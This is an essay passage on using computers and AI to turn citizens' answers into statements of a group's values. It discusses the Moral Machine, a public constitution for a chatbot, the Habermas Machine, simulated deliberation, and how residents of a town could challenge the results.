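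The experiments on constructed preferences support part of Buchanan's argument, but his claim of logical impossibility is too strong. Someone might be able to predict what Mara will choose before she knows it herself, and the studies that followed people for years found that their broad values were fairly stable. Like Moran's argument, Buchanan's works better as a reason not to replace choices with predictions.

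### Whether AI changes the argument

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that very powerful AI would weaken Hayek's case in two ways. It could record local know-how that people used to carry in their heads, and it could process far more information than any human manager. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers. If the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, the firm does better when the managers own the assets they work with. Once the knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is better whenever:

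λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that value the manager could achieve alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership is certain to be better once coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60%.

As evidence that computers already have this effect, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used a program in the 1980s to tell shops when to bake and hand out free samples. They also report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Davidson (2024) had already argued in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that such planning works inside a firm only because markets outside it supply prices. Walmart's sales data can show that a customer loves peppermint ice cream, but they do so by recording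 what she bought when she could have bought something else.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well spread power out. Headquarters also has know-how that is hard to transfer, such as how to market and manage supplies, and AI could give it to a café owner, who would then no longer need the chain. He also doubts that a model of a firm supports such large conclusions about Hayek and socialism, though he says this is outside his main expertise.

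Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines may always have difficulty learning human preferences perfectly, and that predictions work less well for people with unusual tastes. This concession is the most important part of their paper for the question of formulating values. Their model covers how to produce valuable things and takes as given what is valuable. Even if they are right about firms, a central computer could run every care home in the country efficiently and still lack information about what the residents want from one.

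Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues, much as Buchanan does, that taking part in exchange changes what people want, so a planner has no fixed preferences to model. One of its examples is the Sony Walkman, launched in 1979 after the company's surveys had consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. According to the essay, people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed, so no amount of data about what they said they wanted would have revealed that preference.

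The example supports the argument less than it seems to. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. They already valued having music with them, and he worked out what would serve that value. A program given people's basic values might sometimes do the same, though its prediction would remain uncertain until people had tried the product. Cosmos Institute is more persuasive when it argues that every dataset reflects someone's earlier decision about what to record. In the train study, for instance, the researchers decided what comfort meant before they gave the program any data on people's choices.

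Hayek's objection is strongest against a computer that would decide how much care each family gets, because it would need a vast amount of local and changing information. A program that reports what the town's inhabitants think about care needs far less. If the council also wants evidence from real choices, it could give all families caring for an old person the same budget and let them choose between home visits, payments and a place in a care home. Equal budgets would remove much of the advantage that market prices give the rich. These choices would show what families want for their own parents, but not what they think the town owes to other people's parents.

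## Computer-aided statements of a group's values

To find out what residents think they owe other people's parents, the council would have to ask them and turn thousands of answers into a statement. Researchers, AI companies and governments have used computers for this kind of work. It has the three steps that Liscio and colleagues distinguish: identifying values, estimating how each person ranks them, and aggregating the rankings.

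A general list such as Schwartz's would be too broad for identifying the residents' values, since hardly anyone opposes benevolence or security. Experts could read the residents' comments and draw up a list specific to care, but Liscio and colleagues want residents to help write the list and keep it up to date.

Combining people's answers into one group value requires a rule. Suppose three residents rate from 0 to 10 how far the town should put old people's safety above their independence, and answer 2, 3 and 7. A rule that minimises the total distance from all the answers gives 3, while one that minimises the largest distance from any single answer gives 4.5. If the resident who answered 7 exaggerates to 10, the first rule still gives 3, but the second gives 6, which is closer to what she wants. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false answer can have a large effect under the second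 kind of rule. A computer can apply either rule, but the town has to decide which is fair.

Liscio and colleagues use an imagined case to show why computation alone can't do this work. Amber joins an online discussion of COVID-19 rules, and a program estimates that her values differ from society's. The estimate may be wrong because the program's list of values lacks one she cares about, because it misread her, or because it combined people's views badly. Software that asks her about each possibility could help her find the mistake or discover that she does disagree with most people.

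### Forty million decisions and a public constitution

The largest early project was the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car about to have an unavoidable accident and asked whom it should spare. The designers varied the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the potential victims, and whether they were crossing legally. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) reported over 30 million decisions, and the main results, published in *Nature* in 2018, covered nearly 40 million from 233 countries and territories. On average, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in many East Asian countries.

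The sample was large but not representative, since anyone could visit the site and many respondents were young, educated men. Respondents also had to choose between the victims on the screen, even if they thought a car should ignore age. An ethics commission appointed by the German government took that view in 2017, rejecting any distinction between victims by age or sex. Rahwan claimed only that the data could help regulators and carmakers understand what might put people off driverless cars. That claim is more defensible than treating the averages as instructions.

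In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let members of the public propose the principles themselves. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform, to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and the organisers favoured statements with support in every group. Roughly, the score for a statement is:

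score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement supported by 90% of group A and 80% of group B scores 0.72. One supported by 99% of group A and 30% of group B scores about 0.30, even if group A is so large that nearly everyone agrees overall. This scoring protects a minority from rules it rejects, but it also removes whatever the groups disagree about. The final constitution omitted suggestions that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

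Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles (the "public model") and another on its own. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. These results show that public input can produce a usable model, but they are weaker evidence that the model does what the participants wanted, because a participant could ask for fairness and still dislike how a less biased model behaves.

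### The Habermas Machine

Polis combines votes on separate statements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried to produce a single text that a whole group would endorse. They named their system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works like this:

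1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A separate model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election selects the best ones.
4. The participants rank the selected drafts and criticise the winner.
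5. The system uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants rank those and compare the new winner with the old one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, a member of each group acted as mediator and wrote a rival statement, and participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a large bonus, but they were not professionals. Their statements averaged 105 words, compared with 126 for the machine's, but participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

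The groups also became less divided. The gap between the majority's and the minority's share of a group on a claim grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. But groups also seemed to converge in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind.

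Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, but most came from an online recruitment platform. The 200 discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the statements had caused such shifts. The participants heard no expert testimony, so a shared change of opinion was not necessarily better informed.

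### What has followed

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of these experiments. In the nearest recent study, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected with an AI system before they talked to one another. In their groups, the distance between the most extreme opinions shrank by 0.56 on the study's scale during the discussion, compared with 0.45 in groups that reflected without interactive guidance and 0.37 in the remaining groups. All three kinds of group converged, so the AI can account for at most part of the effect. Opinions also moved in the same overall direction in all three conditions, which is some evidence that the AI did not steer people towards a side.

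For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it intends. It reported that people largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they did not. According to OpenAI's later account of the data, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Nobody else rated the added criteria, so the data cannot show whether they had wide support.

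Governments have mostly used language models to sort what people submit. In early 2025, officials in Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents what the area around Bowling Green should be like in 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part through Polis, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to summarise their ideas. That year, the UK government tried a tool, Consult, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult grouped the answers into themes, and officials compared its results with their own. A list of themes is easier to check than a statement of what the public values, because an official can reread the answers under each heading.

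Some researchers want to reduce the work that people do. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a machine can summarise thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. Two other studies give reason for caution. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared six models with a real panel that discussed whether to resume building a plant:

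| | Support for resuming before information or discussion | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | Rose to 59.3% after the panel received information |
| Six simulated panels | Between 29% and 89% | After information and discussion, all six had a majority against; the discussion itself changed support by up to 18 points |

Simulated citizens ended up with similar views whether or not they heard from one another, so their apparent discussion had little to do with the result. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) also reports a small side study in which simulations understated consensus. When 20 people discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, those with and without experience of job hunting largely came to agree. Simulations that started from the same people's views reproduced at most about a third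 of that convergence. If the error can go in either direction, the council couldn't correct for it by assuming that real residents would agree less than simulated ones.

### Whether minority views survive

Tessler and colleagues measured where each opinion and each group statement fell on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. But outside readers saw no clear difference in whether the machine's and the human mediators' statements included the minority's view.

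*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports less encouraging results for ordinary summaries. In one part of the study, 18 language models each summarised 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. The summaries were worse at representing participants who thought their opinion differed from most people's, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. They also represented opinions that a computer identified as unusual less well, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Scores for random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 or 0.002, so the groups' small size alone doesn't explain the gap.

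The scores came from another model, which the researchers had trained on people's ratings of summaries. They correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, so the model may have scored some summaries too low because it handled an unusual opinion poorly. Most of the people who felt they were in a minority did not have unusual opinions. Some had common views but expressed them hesitantly. Someone who linked tariffs to conversations about race had a rare view without realising it, and a safeguard based on asking "Are you in a minority?" would miss people like that.

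Both sets of results can be right. One dissenter in a group of five can criticise the draft, but someone with a rare view among 1,000 people may never see the summary. The council could give dissenters a similar chance by showing a draft to the people it seems to represent worst and asking them what it leaves out. The council would also need to keep their reasons in the statement. A statement could give Mara's father's opinion of care homes exactly its share of the weight and still omit that he fears losing his garden.

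### One word with several meanings

People can also agree on a word and mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed short answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Most people who asked for it just used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more had different ideas of what it requires:

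- Present all sides and let users decide.
- Rely on reputable sources or expert consensus.
- Use claims that have gone through peer review or fact-checking.
- Tell people what is true even if it is unpopular or politically incorrect.

A model could often satisfy several of these requests at once by citing good sources and admitting uncertainty. But they conflict when, for example, a user wants equal space for a view that experts agree is wrong. Other requests openly contradicted each other. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed views. Many people also attached conditions, for example that a model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", which a choice between two answers can't record.

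The percentages only show which values came to mind. The half who did not mention truthfulness presumably don't want to be lied to either. All the respondents were English-speaking online workers. Two people independently sorted a tenth of the answers, and their agreement score was 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is much higher than the score of the five students who labelled the energy survey, but it leaves the smaller differences between values uncertain. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single model of people's preferences is unlikely to capture such disagreements. They are easier to handle in a written statement. If the council's draft says that care should respect "dignity", the council can ask residents whether dignity allows a carer to lock the front door at night, and record where they disagree.

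### Society in the loop

A statement can be accurate without being legitimate, that is, without people having good reason to accept it as speaking for them. Whoever runs the exercise makes choices that can change the result.

| | Questions | Participants | From answers to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Researchers designed the dilemmas | Anyone who visited the site | Researchers estimated average preferences |
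| Public constitution | Participants proposed rules and organisers edited them | About 1,000 Americans | Statements needed support across groups |
| Habermas Machine | A language model wrote them and researchers vetted them | UK residents, 200 of them representative | Ranked voting, after one round of criticism |
| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI used invented requests to a chatbot | Over 1,000 people worldwide | OpenAI decided what to change |

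Rahwan proposed "society in the loop" to deal with this problem. Engineers speak of a human in the loop when, for example, a pilot supervises an autopilot. Everyone on board wants to land safely, so the pilot only has to notice when something goes wrong. Software that controls millions of cars also has to trade passengers' safety against pedestrians', and no expert has the authority to settle that alone. Rahwan therefore wants society to agree on the trade-offs between values and on who benefits and who loses. Engineers would build these decisions into the software, and the public would check whether the software followed them. He compares this to government, where citizens don't manage the details but can replace the people in charge.

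By that comparison, most of these projects include only half of the loop. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that public feedback can help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. But survey respondents can't replace or overrule the company's managers. The survey gives OpenAI information, and control still depends on what OpenAI or a regulator does with it.

Aiming for agreement is also a choice, and a system that rewards agreement may find a compromise when residents would learn more from a clear account of their dispute. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal that should structure deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. That is possible, but their system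 selects drafts by predicted approval, not by how well they describe the dispute.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) proposes letting AI help people reflect, summarise what they write and keep discussions civil, but keeping it away from formal decisions. It also warns that people may prefer validation to challenge, so participants' satisfaction doesn't prove that they deliberated well. This division of labour is sensible for the council, but the AI's role still isn't neutral, because councillors who read only the summary will decide based on what it includes.

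### Can a good measure follow people's values?

A common answer to worries about legitimacy is to let the people affected help design the measure. Ohnesorge (2025) argues in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* that this often conflicts with measuring well. He writes about scientific measurement, not AI, and uses the size of earthquakes as his example.

Nineteenth-century scientists ranked earthquakes by their effects. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, defined by signs that ranged from instrument readings to "general panic". Citizens sent in reports, and the resulting maps showed which places were in danger. But nobody could show that the difference between levels III and V equalled the difference between VII and IX. In 1935, Charles Richter published a scale that gave each earthquake one number, calculated from instrument readings. Its successor measures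 the physical event at the fault, using the area that moved, how far it moved and how rigid the rock was. Differences on this scale have a clear physical meaning, but residents can't tell from the number how badly their own street will shake.

Ohnesorge concludes that scientists may have to redefine what they measure in ways that no longer serve the people who cared about it. If so, he argues, they often can't have both a successful quantity and one that fits those people's values. He wants some other source of legitimacy but does not specify one.

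A single case can't show how often this happens, and seismologists eventually kept both kinds of scale, reviving reports of local effects to reduce risk. The argument is still a useful warning about scores. If residents help the council design a "quality of care" score, they may all accept it even though a rise from 60 to 70 means something quite different from a rise from 70 to 80. Averaging the scores or paying homes for each extra point would then be a mistake. The argument applies less to a written statement of what residents value, which needs no such scale. And when the aim is to measure people's values, a researcher who set those values aside to get a better scale would be measuring something else.

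### How residents could challenge the result

Liscio and colleagues say that people must consent to having their values inferred and must have a way to question the outcome. Amber's case suggests that a resident should be able to object that the list omits something, that the program misread her, or that it combined the answers unfairly. To argue that the answers were combined unfairly, she needs to know which rule was used and what other reasonable rules would have produced. If the council's conclusion changes under a rule that protects the person furthest from the group's result, the council should publish both results.

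Language models make some objections difficult to check. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the Habermas Machine, acknowledges that the opacity of such models can undermine the legitimacy of what they produce. Anyone can inspect the rule for counting votes, but the votes in the simulated election are predictions, which may be less accurate for people who don't write standard English. The system might draft 32 statements and show the group only a few. A participant can reject those, but she can't choose a better one that the system discarded because it wrongly predicted her vote. Publishing the discarded drafts would let her find it.

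Someone also has to decide when to stop. The researchers behind the Habermas Machine decided in advance to stop after one round of criticism. Liscio and colleagues suggest considering whether the results are still changing, whether participants are satisfied and how much more effort they would have to make. A fixed limit at least prevents organisers from stopping as soon as they like the answer. The council could set a limit and say when residents may reopen the question and who has to answer their objections.

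### Does agreement show what the group valued before?

If the residents endorse the final draft, it may express what they already valued, the process may have changed their minds, or they may accept it only because the procedure was fair. Tessler and colleagues have some evidence on this. At the end of 66.6% of rounds, participants said that the group's final statement expressed their current view best, ahead of their own original paragraph. In 60.3% of rounds, they said that their view had not changed. They must have said both in at least 26.9% of rounds, as one would expect if the machine had helped them articulate something they already thought.

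However, their reports may be wrong. People in the choice-blindness experiment also defended reversed answers as their own. In another 30.1% of rounds, participants said they had moved closer to the group. People can also approve a draft because it is vague. Mara, her father and the taxpayer could all endorse "The town should help old people live with dignity and spend public money responsibly" and still disagree about every item in the budget.

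A better test would randomly assign similar residents to groups that start from different drafts. If the groups endorsed incompatible statements, agreement within a group could not show what its members had valued beforehand. Each person would then privately apply their group's statement to a few cases, such as whether the town should pay Mara to stay at home with her father. If members of the same group gave opposite answers, they would have agreed on the statement's wording but not on how to apply it.

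Like Gilbert's poetry group, the residents may still be committed to a statement they did not believe before. The council could then report that the residents who took part adopted the statement in March, which would be true even if the discussion had changed their minds. To say that the town had valued these things all along, the council would need evidence from before the discussion.
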